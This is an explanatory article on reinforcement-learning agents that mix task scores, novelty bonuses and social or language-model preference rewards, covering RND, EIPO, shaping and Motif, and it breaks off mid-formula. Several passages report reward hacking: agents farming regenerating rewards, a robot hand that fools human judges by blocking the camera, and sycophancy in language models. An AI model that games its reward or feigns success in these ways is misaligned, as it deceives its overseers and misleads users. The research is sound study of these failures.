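# Agents trained on task, curiosity and social rewards together

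## The three kinds of reward and how they are combined

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, called the reward, that measures how well it is doing. Over many attempts, it shifts towards actions that bring more reward. Most textbook agents have a single reward, such as the score of a video game. Researchers have also built agents that learn from a combination of a task score, a bonus for finding something new, and approval or examples from people or other agents. Such combinations can teach an agent things that the task score alone would not, but they can also go wrong, and the problems often start with how the signals are added together.

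Two terms come up constantly. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes. The return is the total reward that the agent collects over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. The value of a policy π is the return one expects from following it:

J(π) = E[ r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + … ]

Here r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E means the average over random outcomes, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one, and a reward 1,000 steps away counts for almost nothing. The goal of training is to find a policy with a high J.

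In *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, Barto (2012) describes the source of reward as a critic, a component that scores the agent's behaviour without telling it what it should have done. He stresses that the same learning methods work whatever the critic responds to. This lets designers combine rewards from quite different sources.

### Three labels and a dispute

Task reward, or extrinsic reward, is what the environment or the designer gives an agent for progress on a stated task. For a child learning the piano, the exam mark is task reward. Intrinsic reward comes from the agent's own experience or knowledge rather than from success at the task, as when the child tries a chord just because it is new. In software, it might be the error in the agent's prediction of what it will see next, or a bonus that shrinks each time the agent returns to the same state. A social signal comes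 from other people or agents, as approval (such as the piano teacher's nod), as influence over them, or as a demonstration to copy.

Researchers disagree about how to draw the lines between kinds of reward. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, complain that their colleagues confuse "intrinsic" with "internal", and they illustrate the difference with a child doing homework. If the child does it to escape punishment, the motive is external and extrinsic. If the child does it to get a dream job one day, the motive is internal, because nobody else is enforcing it, but still extrinsic, because the homework serves a further end. The motive is intrinsic only if the child does it for the enjoyment of the maths. Their own definition, which builds on the work of the psychologist Daniel Berlyne, is stricter and counts a motive as intrinsic if it depends on comparing pieces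 of information (how novel, surprising or incongruous they are), regardless of what the information means. A drive to seek surprises meets this definition, but hunger does not, even though it is internal.

Barto raises a similar concern. In his view, an organism generates all its reward signals internally, even those triggered by a pat on the head or a word of praise, so rewards can't be classified as extrinsic or intrinsic by where they are generated. He settles on a continuum from clearly extrinsic to clearly intrinsic. Baldassarre (2019), in *Intrinsic Motivations and Open-ended Learning*, classifies motivations by function instead. A robot's extrinsic motivations serve its user's goals immediately, while its intrinsic ones build knowledge and skills that are useful later.

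The dispute is partly about words, but it affects how people classify real systems. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) classifies a method by Klissarov and colleagues as intrinsic. The reward in that method comes from an AI model's preferences between pairs of observations, yet the survey lists other rewards learned from AI preferences as extrinsic. The Klissarov reward would not be intrinsic under Oudeyer and Kaplan's test, since a model that judges descriptions of events is responding to what they mean. Under the definitions above, it is a social signal because another agent makes the judgement.

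Sorting rewards by source helps show what an agent might exploit. An agent can exploit a bonus for prediction error wherever predictions stay bad, and a bonus from a judge wherever the judge is wrong. The categories can still overlap. For example, if the designers have no score and instead ask a person which behaviour is better, the person's answer is both the social signal and the task reward.

### Adding the signals up

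The usual method is a weighted sum:

r = r_task + λ·r_intrinsic + μ·r_social

The numbers λ and μ are the mixing weights. Yu and colleagues write the two-part version as λ·r_intrinsic + (1 − λ)·r_task, which is equivalent after rescaling, but a weight of 0.5 in their form equals a weight of 1 in the form above. Task reward is often already a sum. Yu and colleagues describe a standard simulated walking task whose designers combined a reward for staying upright, a reward for moving forward and a penalty for effort.

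A curiosity bonus with a small weight can still add up to as much as the task reward if the agent receives it at every step. Suppose the bonus is 1 per step, its weight λ is 0.01, and an episode (one run of the game) lasts 5,000 steps. The bonus then adds 0.01 × 5,000 = 50 to the episode's total reward, the same amount as a task reward of 50 given once, on completion.

The agent's behaviour depends on how the totals differ between policies. If completing the task ends the episode and the agent could do it at step 1,000, then at λ = 0.01 finishing earns 50 + 10 = 60, while wandering until time runs out earns 50. At λ = 0.02, finishing earns 70 and wandering earns 100. Wandering earns more than finishing once λ exceeds 0.0125.

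Discounting further reduces the value of a late task reward relative to earlier bonuses. With γ = 0.999, the stream of small bonuses (at λ = 0.01) is worth about 9.9 at the start of the episode, while a task reward of 50 at step 5,000 is worth about 0.34. The balance also changes during training. Baldassarre points out that intrinsic motivations based on learning tend to disappear for good once the agent has acquired the relevant knowledge, whereas hunger comes back. A weight that works well early in training may therefore work poorly later. Potential-based shaping, one form of added reward, provably leaves the best policy for the task unchanged, but most bonuses lack this guarantee.

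Designers can also put a constraint on one component. For example, they can maximise the game score among policies whose approval rating stays above a floor. People can argue sensibly about where to set the floor, which is hard to do with λ. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) mentions constrained training and composite rewards as proposed remedies for language models that overfit a learned reward.

An agent that switches between sources of reward doesn't have to weigh them against each other while only one is active. Baldassarre describes a robotics competition that works this way. In the first phase, a simulated robot with a camera, an arm and a gripper plays with objects and receives no goal or reward from outside. In the second, the organisers ask it to recreate particular arrangements of those objects and score the result. He adds that when both kinds of motivation run in parallel, the robot needs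 some mechanism to arbitrate between them, so they have to be weighed after all.

Finally, a training formula may contain terms that are not rewards. An entropy bonus favours policies that spread their choices over several actions. It is calculated from the policy's action probabilities, regardless of what happens in the game. A KL penalty also depends on those probabilities, and it grows as they move away from a reference policy's. An auxiliary loss trains the agent's network on a side task, such as predicting the next image. Each of these terms has its own coefficient and appears in the same equation as the rewards, so it is easy to mistake for another goal the designers had.

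### Rewards learned from comparisons

An agent trained on human approval may need thousands of hours of play, too many for a person to score every step. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) addressed this by training a reward model, a network that predicts how a person would rate an outcome and supplies the reward in that person's place. While the agent acted and learned from the predicted reward, the software picked pairs of one- to two-second clips of its behaviour, and a person marked one as better, called them equal or declined to compare them. Throughout, the network adjusted its predictions to fit the answers so far.

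The fitting rests on a formula known as the Bradley–Terry model. Add up the predicted reward over each clip and call the totals R₁ and R₂. The model's probability that the person prefers clip 1 is

P(1 over 2) = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(R₁ − R₂)))

This is the logistic curve. Equal totals give 50%, a lead of 1 gives about 73%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. Training minimises −log P for the choice the person actually made, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily. If the model gave a clip an 88% chance of being chosen, the penalty is about 0.13 if the person chose it and about 2.1 if they chose the other. Christiano and colleagues compare the scheme to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings is used to estimate who will win. They also assumed that people answer at random 10% of the time, which caps the predicted probability at 95%.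 The approach needed human feedback on less than 1% of the agent's interactions with its environment.

Only the difference R₁ − R₂ enters the formula. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical work on deep learning, notes that adding the same constant to both scores changes no prediction, so a raw score is not an absolute measure of how good something is. This is a problem for a mixed reward. If 1 is added to the predicted reward of every step, the model fits comparisons between equally long clips exactly as well as before, but an agent that can prolong its episodes now has a reason to do so. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned reward to an average of zero and a fixed spread for this sort of reason. A value of μ therefore means little unless one knows what rescaling came before it.

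Later papers use the formula outside its original setting. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025) combines intrinsic and social signals, using the formula to steer an agent that is learning varied behaviours towards the ones people prefer. In *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), a model that handles both images and text supplies the preference labels for a simulated robot arm instead of a human rater.

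### No final task, and rewards that miss the point

Several of the settings in which researchers mix rewards are open-ended, meaning they have no fixed final task. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) call a process open-ended if an observer will always see something new to them, however long they have already watched. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, add that the novelty must be learnable, so that the more an observer has seen, the better they can predict what follows. Television static does not qualify, because a viewer who has learned the statistics of the noise has nothing more to learn from it. They say a real agent can meet the definition for a while and then stop. One trained on a huge family of simulated tasks produced new abilities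 for about a month before the novelty levelled off.

Researchers can evaluate a chess agent by counting its wins, but they have no such measure for an agent without a final task. Sigaud and colleagues observe that two agents that set their own goals may follow completely different learning paths, with perhaps no common basis for comparison. An agent's total reward doesn't solve this problem, because it changes whenever someone changes the weighting λ.

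A high total can also come from reward hacking, in which an agent earns high reward as the designers wrote it but defeats the objective they intended. In *AI Finds A Way*, Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026) distinguish cases where the reward itself is flawed from cases where the agent finds a bug or gap in its environment, though they say the boundary is fuzzy. Their best-known example is a boat-racing agent trained on the score of the game CoastRunners. It circled a lagoon hitting targets that kept reappearing, caught fire, and never finished the race, yet scored about 20% higher than human players on average.

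A StarCraft II case from the same collection resembles the wandering agent above. The designers rewarded agents for damaging enemy units and their shields, some of which grow back. The agents let the shields regenerate and shot them down again, because the repeated small rewards added up to more than the reward for finishing the fight. Agents can exploit social rewards too. When people judged from a single camera view whether a robot hand was holding an object, the robot learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. In language models, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) lists wordiness and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) among the results of training on learned ratings.

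Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They distinguish the proxy reward, which the designers wrote, from the true reward, which captures what the designers want. The pair is hackable if there are two policies that the two rewards rank in opposite orders.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Suppose the proxy gives a reward of 1 for each room. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the proxy never reverses a true ranking. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone (2 against 1), although the kitchen alone is truly better (3 against 2.5). The owner wants everything the proxy rewards, so the weights alone cause the failure. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated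 Proxies* (2026) calls this kind of error misweighting, one of three kinds in a classification from Pan and colleagues.

Skalse and colleagues prove that if every policy is allowed, including those that choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable only when the two rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. They acknowledge that this is a worst-case standard. A pair counts as hackable if any change of policy would raise one reward and lower the other, however unlikely training is to find that change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a test that can be applied to an actual agent. Under this test, hacking has occurred when optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under some base policy, such as typical human driving. The result depends on the choice of base policy, and the test requires some way to measure the true reward.

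Some failures of this general kind do not come from the reward. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from goal misgeneralization, in which a capable agent pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct. Reweighting the reward components would not fix goal misgeneralization.

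## Game score plus a novelty bonus in Atari and Pokémon Red

Montezuma's Revenge is an Atari game in which the player moves through a maze of rooms, collecting keys and dodging skulls and laser gates. The first level has 24 rooms, and even with perfect play the rewards are hundreds of steps apart. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards et al., 2018) reports that an agent acting at random picks up the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. An agent trained only on the score therefore gets very little feedback. Adding a novelty bonus more than tripled the average score of the paper's agent. In some other Atari games, though, the same kind of bonus has made agents play much worse.

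### Counting visits

The simplest novelty bonus is based on visit counts. The agent tracks the number of times n it has visited each state and receives a bonus that shrinks as n grows, usually 1/n or 1/√n, multiplied by the mixing weight λ. With 1/√n, the bonus for the hundredth visit is a tenth of the bonus for the first.

A small example shows how this biases the agent. Suppose it takes one of two routes through a grid in each episode. Route A crosses 3 new cells and ends with a task reward of 1, while route B crosses 9 new cells and has no task reward. The n-th visit to a cell gives a novelty bonus of λ/√n, rewards are not discounted, and the agent always takes the route with the higher total. In the first episode, the total is 1 + 3λ for A and 9λ for B, so the agent takes B if λ exceeds 1/6.

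Now set λ = 0.5. If the agent is about to take route A for the a-th time or route B for the b-th time, the totals are

A: 1 + 1.5/√a  B: 4.5/√b

The agent takes B in the first three episodes, when its reward is 4.50, 3.18 and 2.60, against 2.50 for A. In the fourth episode B's reward has dropped to 2.25, so the agent takes A and collects the task reward for the first time. That pass reduces A's novelty bonus, lowering its total to 2.06, so the agent returns to B in the fifth episode. It then alternates between the routes, taking B less and less often. It takes B for the tenth time after 12 passes along A, and for the fifteenth after about 85. It cannot choose B more than 20 times, because the 21st visit would give a reward of 4.5/√21, or about 0.98, which is less than the task reward alone.

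In general, B stops being competitive after roughly 81λ² visits, where λ is the bonus's weight, so doubling the weight quadruples the number of possible detours. If the bonus never fades, B remains the better option in every episode, worth 4.5 to A's 2.5. How quickly the bonus fades therefore matters as much as its weight.

Real agents change their behaviour more slowly than this one because they have to estimate the totals from experience. Morere and Ramos (2020), in *Intrinsic Exploration as Multi-Objective RL*, point out that a bonus lingers in the agent's value estimates after the novelty has gone. The agent then explores too much and can get stuck going back and forth between neighbouring states.

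Counting also fails when the state is a screen image, because most images never occur twice and so their counts stay at 1. One solution is a pseudo-count, which is derived from a model of how common each kind of image has been so far. An image the agent has never seen can then have a positive count if it resembles familiar ones. Burda and colleagues report that a 2016 agent using pseudo-counts reached 15 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge.

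### Random network distillation

Burda and colleagues replaced the counter with two neural networks, in a method called random network distillation (RND). It works as follows:

1. The target network starts with random weights and never changes. It turns each screen into a list of numbers. The numbers have no meaning, but the same screen always produces the same list.
2. The predictor network learns to reproduce the target's output on the screens that the agent visits.
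3. The bonus for a screen is the squared difference between the two outputs, ‖predictor(s) − target(s)‖².

The predictor has been trained on familiar screens, so its error there is small. Its error is usually large on an unfamiliar screen, so the agent receives a large bonus.

The bonus would disappear even in places the agent has never been if the learning algorithm were good enough to make the predictor copy the target perfectly. Burda and colleagues checked for this using images of handwritten digits. They trained the predictor mostly on zeros, with varying numbers of examples of one other digit, then measured its error on new images of that digit. The error fell as the number of examples grew, so the predictor had not simply learned to copy the target everywhere.

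Prediction errors vary greatly in size between games and during training, which makes any fixed λ hard to interpret. Burda and colleagues therefore divided the bonus by a running estimate of how much the total bonus varied. They also rescaled the screens, because the frozen target cannot adapt to images that are unusually bright or dark.

The researchers also had to decide whether the bonus stream should end at "game over". If it does, an agent trying a risky jump towards a secret room stands to lose all its future novelty, and becomes too cautious. So they let the bonus stream continue into the next game. They could not do the same with the score, since the agent could then collect an easy reward near the start, die on purpose and repeat. Their agent estimates the future value of each stream separately and adds the two estimates. This also allows different discount factors, and the best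 results came from 0.999 for the score and 0.99 for the bonus. When both streams ended with the game, estimating their values separately did not in itself improve results.

The baseline for RND was the same learning algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trained on the game score alone. In Montezuma's Revenge, RND averaged 8,152 points, against 2,497 for PPO and 4,753 for an average human. In Venture, RND scored 1,859 and PPO scored 0. RND also did better in Private Eye, though both were far below human level. The bonus made little difference in Gravitar and Solaris, and in Pitfall! neither agent found any positive reward.

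Agents that received only the bonus, with no score, still found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. In this game, seeking novelty also advances the task, since an agent needs keys to open doors and doors lead to new rooms.

The game score and the novelty bonus align less well later on. Once the agent had collected all the points it could reliably get, it often kept jumping back and forth over a moving skull or stepping between laser gates. Burda and colleagues suggest that these dangerous moments stay novel because they are hard to reach and therefore rare in the agent's experience.

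The bonus also failed to teach the agent to save its keys. The level has four keys and six doors, each key works once, and the last room is behind two doors. The agent must so leave some easy doors shut, even though opening them gives an immediate reward. The novelty bonus it could expect from saving keys was too small to make up for the lost reward, and it found the strategy only rarely, by accident.

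*Exploration by Random Distribution Distillation* (2025) addresses inconsistencies in RND's bonus by sampling the target's output from a normal distribution, which makes it possible to calculate how the bonus will shrink. The calculation assumes that different states are independent, which may not be true of states that look alike.

### The same bonus in 61 games

Burda and colleagues had picked six games that are hard to explore. In *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022) tested RND on 61 Atari games, most of which are easier to explore. They compared pairs of runs on the same game, one with the bonus and one without. The run with the bonus scored higher 49% of the time (95% confidence interval 46% to 52%), so across all the games the bonus was about as likely to hurt as to help.

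The average combines large gains in some games with large drops in others. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent scored almost nothing without the bonus and 2,280 with it, but in James Bond its score was 13,416 without the bonus and only 3,972 with it.

The scale of the task reward explains part of the loss. When Chen and colleagues rescaled the task reward by its own variability, as Burda and colleagues had done with the bonus, the agent with the bonus scored 13,474 in James Bond, which recovered the whole loss in that game. But some loss remained in other games, such as Star Gunner, where the rescaled version scored about 20% less than the agent without a bonus.

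One alternative is to tune λ separately for each game. Chen and colleagues tried five values in each of six games. The value at which the bonus and task reward were about equal ranged from 5 in Venture to 388 in Enduro. A balance that greatly improved the James Bond score made the agent worse in Yars' Revenge, and no rule for choosing λ worked in all six games.

### EIPO: a constraint in place of a weight

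Chen and colleagues proposed Extrinsic-Intrinsic Policy Optimization (EIPO), which adjusts the balance during training. Write J_E(π) for the task reward that a policy π can expect, and J_E+I(π) for the task reward plus the bonus. EIPO aims to

maximise J_E+I(π), subject to J_E(π) = the highest possible J_E

The policy has to earn as much task reward as the best policy for the task, and the bonus only affects the choice among policies that do. In the two-route example, only route A meets this condition, for any value of λ.

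To solve the problem, EIPO uses a Lagrange multiplier, a number α that sets a price for breaking the constraint. The objective becomes

J_E+I(π) + α·(J_E(π) − the highest possible J_E)

The highest possible J_E is the same for every policy, so the agent in effect learns from the reward (1 + α)·r_task + r_intrinsic. For the two routes, with λ = 0.5 and a bonus that never fades, route A is now worth (1 + α) + 1.5 and route B is still worth 4.5, so A is worth more when α exceeds 2.

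Nobody knows the highest possible task reward in advance, so EIPO trains a second policy on the task reward alone and uses its performance as a stand-in. After each round of training, it updates the multiplier:

α ← α − β·(J_E(mixed policy) − J_E(task policy))

Here β is a small step size. If the mixed policy earns 0 and the task policy earns 1, the difference is −1 and α rises by β. If the mixed policy earns more task reward than the task policy, α falls and the bonus counts for more. If neither policy has found any task reward yet, the difference is 0 and α does not rise, so the agent can keep exploring, which matters in a game like Montezuma's Revenge.

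The two policies take turns playing the game, and EIPO uses the games each one plays to improve the other. The task policy can therefore benefit from anything the mixed policy discovered through curiosity. A policy can only learn from another's games if the two behave similarly, so EIPO limits how much their action probabilities can differ in each update. Training switches between the policies when progress stalls. Chen and colleagues found that switching at every update made the results worse, probably because neither policy had enough time to learn.

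The first test of EIPO used a small grid with a task reward at the top and coloured dots along a corridor at the bottom. The dots changed position in every episode, so they kept generating a novelty bonus. They distracted the RND agent, which did worse than an agent with no bonus, while EIPO did better than both. EIPO's multiplier fell for about the first 500,000 steps, while the agent was exploring, and began to rise after about a million, once the agent had found the task reward.

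The table below gives average scores for seven Atari games, with each method run at least five times. "Decaying" means the bonus shrinks on a fixed schedule. "Decoupled" means a KL penalty keeps a mixed policy and a task policy close, without a constraint on task reward. Both, like EIPO, use the rescaled task reward.

| Game | Task reward only | RND | RND, rescaled task reward | Decaying | Decoupled | EIPO |
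|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 0 | 2,280 | 2,500 | 2,217 | 0 | 2,485 |
| Venture | 102 | 1,150 | 1,349 | 1,452 | 1,439 | 1,146 |
| James Bond | 13,416 | 3,972 | 13,474 | 12,322 | 14,996 | 15,352 |
| Star Gunner | 21,036 | 16,395 | 16,885 | 32,326 | 42,300 | 50,798 |
| Gopher | 5,544 | 13,036 | 2,860 | 11,035 | 9,965 | 4,929 |
| Asterix | 14,313 | 14,113 | 16,873 | 20,078 | 11,292 | 12,472 |
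| Crazy Climber | 151,203 | 147,677 | 135,970 | 140,334 | 138,957 | 137,036 |

Across all 61 games, an EIPO run beat a run without a bonus 65% of the time, compared with 49% for RND. EIPO beat the decaying bonus 59% of the time. The decoupled version did no better against runs without a bonus than rescaled RND did, which suggests that much of EIPO's advantage comes from the constraint and not just from pairing two similar policies.

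EIPO's average score was 13% below the task-only agent's in Asterix and 9% below in Crazy Climber, so the averages don't quite support Chen and colleagues' description of EIPO as matching or beating that agent in every game. With so few runs per game, though, gaps of that size could be chance. In Gopher, EIPO lost all of the large gain that plain RND had brought and scored 11% less than the task-only agent.

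To test whether EIPO loses the benefits of curiosity in games where curiosity helps, Chen and colleagues also compared it with RND on 30 games in which RND beat the task-only agent. They divided every score by the task-only agent's score, which gave an average of 436 for EIPO and 385 for RND. Nearly all of this comes from Montezuma's Revenge, where the task-only agent averaged 0.2 points. RND scored 2,280, about 11,400 times the task-only score, and that alone adds 380 to its average over 30 games. The medians are more informative. They were 1.13 for EIPO and 1.22 for RND, so by this measure EIPO kept part of the benefit. The comparison favours RND, because the games were chosen for its success in them.

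EIPO can reduce the bonus but not remove it, because the bonus's weight relative to the task reward, 1/(1 + α), never reaches zero. This caused trouble when Chen and colleagues replaced RND with ICM, an older bonus that rewards errors in predicting what happens next. In Kaboom, the screen flashes bright colours when the player dies, so ICM gave the agent a large bonus for dying. EIPO narrowed the resulting gap in score. In Enduro, where the bonus and the task conflicted more strongly, EIPO still did worse than the task-only agent. EIPO also has its own settings, the starting value of α and the step size β, and values that suited RND may not suit other bonuses.

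### Shaping, fading and separate learning

Potential-based shaping avoids the bias altogether, but it only works for added rewards of a particular form. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, it receives the extra reward

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

Over an episode that runs from s₀ to s_T, the discounted extra rewards add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

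The extra rewards form a telescoping sum. Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, and the two cancel. If the final state always has a potential of zero, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it starts, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the best policy stays the best. For example, with γ = 1 and potentials of 0, 2, 5 and 0 along a path, the extra rewards are +2, +3 and −5, which sum to zero. Chen and colleagues use the same cancellation in deriving EIPO.

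An ordinary novelty bonus breaks these conditions because it pays the agent for entering a new cell and takes nothing back when the agent leaves. The nine new cells on route B really do add 9λ to its total. A designer could use novelty as the potential instead, so that the agent repays each bonus on leaving. However, several things can still go wrong:

- If a cell's novelty drops between the agent's arrival and its departure, the agent repays less than it received.
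- If episodes can end in states with different potentials, the agent has a reason to prefer some endings over others.
- If the bonus has a different discount factor from the task reward, as in RND, the terms no longer cancel.

Even when the cancellation works, the extra reward can only speed up learning, so it can't make a detour worthwhile in itself, which is the purpose of a novelty bonus.

A designer can also let the bonus fade on a schedule. This eventually removes the bias, but the agent may stop exploring too soon. Suppose λ starts at 0.5 in the two-route example and halves after each episode. The agent takes route B once and never goes back, which would be a mistake if B led to a large reward that took several attempts to find. Chen and colleagues found that a decaying bonus did better than plain RND overall. In most games, EIPO's multiplier also shifted the agent from exploring towards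 collecting points. In some games it shifted the agent in the opposite direction, which a schedule that only fades cannot do. In one of these, Carnival, the score jumped near the end of training as the bonus gained weight.

Morere and Ramos's agent learns separate values for future task reward (Q) and future bonuses (U). It chooses actions by the total Q + κU, where κ is the mixing weight. On the first pass through the two routes, Q is 1 for A and 0 for B, while U is 3 for A and 9 for B. With κ = 0.5, the agent prefers B, by 4.5 to 2.5. If the designer lowers κ to 0.1, it immediately prefers A, by 1.3 to 0.9, and with κ = 0 it stops exploring. An agent that stored only the totals would have to relearn them after each change to κ. In their experiments, which included a simulated robot arm, keeping the values separate worked better than adding the bonus to the reward. Someone still has to decide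 when to change κ, but the separate values show what the agent would do for the task alone.

Like EIPO, *CIM* (Zheng, Ma and Wang, 2022) sets the weight through a constraint, using a Lagrange multiplier to shrink the bonus as the agent learns. It also restricts what counts as novel. The full state of a simulated humanoid robot has 376 dimensions, and an agent can keep finding novelty in odd combinations of joint movements. CIM rewards novelty in only two dimensions that matter for the task, such as the robot's position on a map. The designers must therefore know in advance which dimensions matter.

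Caron, Hicks and Mavroudis (2025) note in *On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* that the ordinary weighted sum can be seen as a constrained problem, in which the agent maximises task reward subject to a minimum amount of exploration. EIPO instead sets a minimum on task reward, which fits better when exploration is only a means to a higher score.

### The noisy-TV problem and Pokémon Red

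All of these methods adjust how much the bonus counts, so they help less when the bonus measures the wrong thing. One example is the noisy-TV problem, in which an agent earns a bonus whenever it fails to predict what it will see next. If the agent comes across a television showing static, it can never predict the next image, so the bonus never fades and the agent stays in front of the screen.

A bonus based on prediction error rewards the agent even when more exploration won't improve its predictions. If the agent has seen too few examples, more exploration will help. But a prediction may also be wrong because the outcome is random or because the agent's model is too simple to capture it.

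Burda and colleagues saw the problem in practice when they changed RND's predictor to predict the next screen's features from the current screen and action. In Montezuma's Revenge, this agent ended up moving back and forth between two rooms. Their version of the game sometimes repeats the previous action at random, so an agent at the boundary can't tell whether its next step will take it into the other room. The modified agent averaged 400 points, compared with 8,152 for RND.

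RND avoids this trap because its predictor only has to reproduce a fixed function of the current screen. Once both rooms are familiar, the bonus is small whichever one the agent ends up in. An RND agent can still be distracted by a source of screens that are always new, as it was by the coloured dots in Chen and colleagues' grid.

Pokémon Red is a role-playing game in which a player may take tens of thousands of actions before earning a badge. Dharna and colleagues include an account by Whidden, who trained an agent to play it. Whidden designed the first reward function to encourage the agent to explore the map. The software kept a collection of shrunken screen images and compared each new screen with them. If none was similar enough, the software rewarded the agent and added the new screen to the collection.

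At first this worked well, and the agent quickly learned to leave the starting room. Then it got stuck in a part of the starting town with animated water, flowers and people walking about, because their movements kept producing screens that the software counted as new. Five moving things with four possible appearances each can produce 4⁵ = 1,024 different images while the player stands still. Collecting these rewards was much easier than walking to the next town. As in the earlier example, this was close to a route B whose reward never fades, because each combination counted as a new cell.

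Whidden fixed the problem by raising the novelty threshold, so that a screen had to differ more from the stored ones to earn a reward. The animations no longer earned rewards, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. Lowering λ would have worked less well because it would also have reduced the reward for reaching new towns.

With a higher threshold, small but important changes on the screen may no longer count as new. Dharna and colleagues suggest giving the agent more abstract observations, for example that flowers are present but not their exact shape, though they warn that it might then find new sources of endless novelty at that level. It helped that the cause of the original problem was easy to see, but they expect such causes to be harder to identify in more complex environments.

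A more general remedy is to reward learning progress, meaning how much the agent's predictions improve. The agent earns 0.5 if its error in a new room falls from 0.9 to 0.4, but nothing in front of the television if its error there stays at 0.9. Burda and colleagues object that measuring this improvement takes a lot of computation, which makes such methods hard to use at the scale of their experiments.

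Caron and colleagues study a related bonus called information gain, which measures how much an observation reduces the agent's uncertainty about how its environment works. An agent that watches repeated flips of a fair coin, without knowing that the coin is fair, never gets better at predicting the next flip, so a bonus for prediction error continues for ever. But its estimate of how often the coin lands heads improves. If it starts with no idea at all, its uncertainty (one standard deviation) is about 14 percentage points after 10 flips and under 2 after 1,000. The information gained from each further flip shrinks towards zero.

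Caron and colleagues prove that bonuses of this kind fade to zero once the agent is certain enough about its environment. In practice, they use approximations, such as training several models and using their disagreement to measure uncertainty, so the bonus is only as reliable as the approximation.

Neither remedy directs the agent's curiosity toward the task. An agent can make real progress in learning facts that are irrelevant to the task, and a large game may contain endless facts of this kind. In NetHack, researchers have tried to address this problem by using a language model to judge which events matter.

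### Several bonuses at once

Different bonuses notice different things, so researchers have also combined them. One reason is that a long-term bonus, such as RND's, stops paying for a place once the agent knows it well, even if the agent has to pass through it again to reach somewhere new. A second bonus that resets in every episode can make up for this. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Hybrid Intrinsic Reward Model*, compared four ways of combining bonuses. Suppose that at some step one bonus is 0.8 and another is 0.01:

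- Adding them gives 0.81, so the larger one dominates.
- Multiplying them gives 0.008, so the agent earns little unless both are high.
- Taking the maximum gives 0.8 and ignores the smaller one.
- Cycling uses one bonus at this step and the other at the next.

Yuan and colleagues tested these methods on eight tasks from MiniGrid, a set of simple grid puzzles, and eight from Procgen, a set of games with randomly generated levels. Cycling was the most reliable method overall and gave the best result in six of the eight MiniGrid tasks. They think cycling keeps the bonuses from pushing the agent toward different behaviors at once. The size of the total bonus may also matter, since a sum of several bonuses is larger than any one of them unless its weights are reduced to match.

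More bonuses did not always help. Combinations of three tended to do best in MiniGrid and combinations of two in Procgen, where adding more made the agent worse in some games. Each extra bonus also slowed training.

Combining bonuses did not settle how much total weight to give them. Yuan and colleagues let that weight decay during training, but they chose its starting value by testing 0.1, 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0 on each set of tasks. The best value was 0.25 for MiniGrid and 0.1 for Procgen.

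## Game reward plus a language model's preferences in NetHack

NetHack is a dungeon game first released in 1987. The player has to fetch an amulet from the bottom of a dungeon about 50 levels deep and carry it back to the surface, and the game generates a new dungeon every time. Software can easily detect a win, but Dharna and colleagues point out that wins are too rare to teach an agent anything. Researchers therefore usually train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold or descends to a new level. However, in a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed on the early levels and kept killing monsters instead of making progress towards the amulet.

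Novelty bonuses such as RND have brought little improvement in NetHack, which contains so many unfamiliar things that novelty is a poor guide to which of them matter. A human who finds a key knows that it probably opens something, but an agent has to learn this by trial and error. In *Motif*, Klissarov, D'Oro and colleagues (2023) tried to supply this common sense by rewarding events that a language model judged promising.

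### How Motif turns preferences into rewards

In the first of Motif's three phases, a language model compares game events. On 10% to 20% of its screens, NetHack shows a short text message such as "The door opens." Klissarov and colleagues collected about 10 million screens from agents that were learning to play for the score, and drew 500,000 pairs from them. They asked Llama 2 70B, a language model from Meta, which message in each pair was the better sign of progress. The model saw only the messages and never chose an action. Its prompt told it to write out its knowledge of NetHack, compare the two messages, and answer with the first, the second or neither. The prompt also included a hint to prefer agents that maximise the score, for instance by killing monsters, collecting gold or going downstairs.

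The language model's reasoning was not always sound. In one comparison, it preferred a message about a staircase up and an orcish helmet to "It's solid stone," partly because the staircase might lead deeper into the dungeon. A staircase up leads to a shallower level.

In the second phase, a reward model learns to predict these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula, this time scoring single messages instead of video clips. If P is the predicted probability that the language model prefers the first message, the penalty for a "neither" answer is

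−½ log P − ½ log(1 − P)

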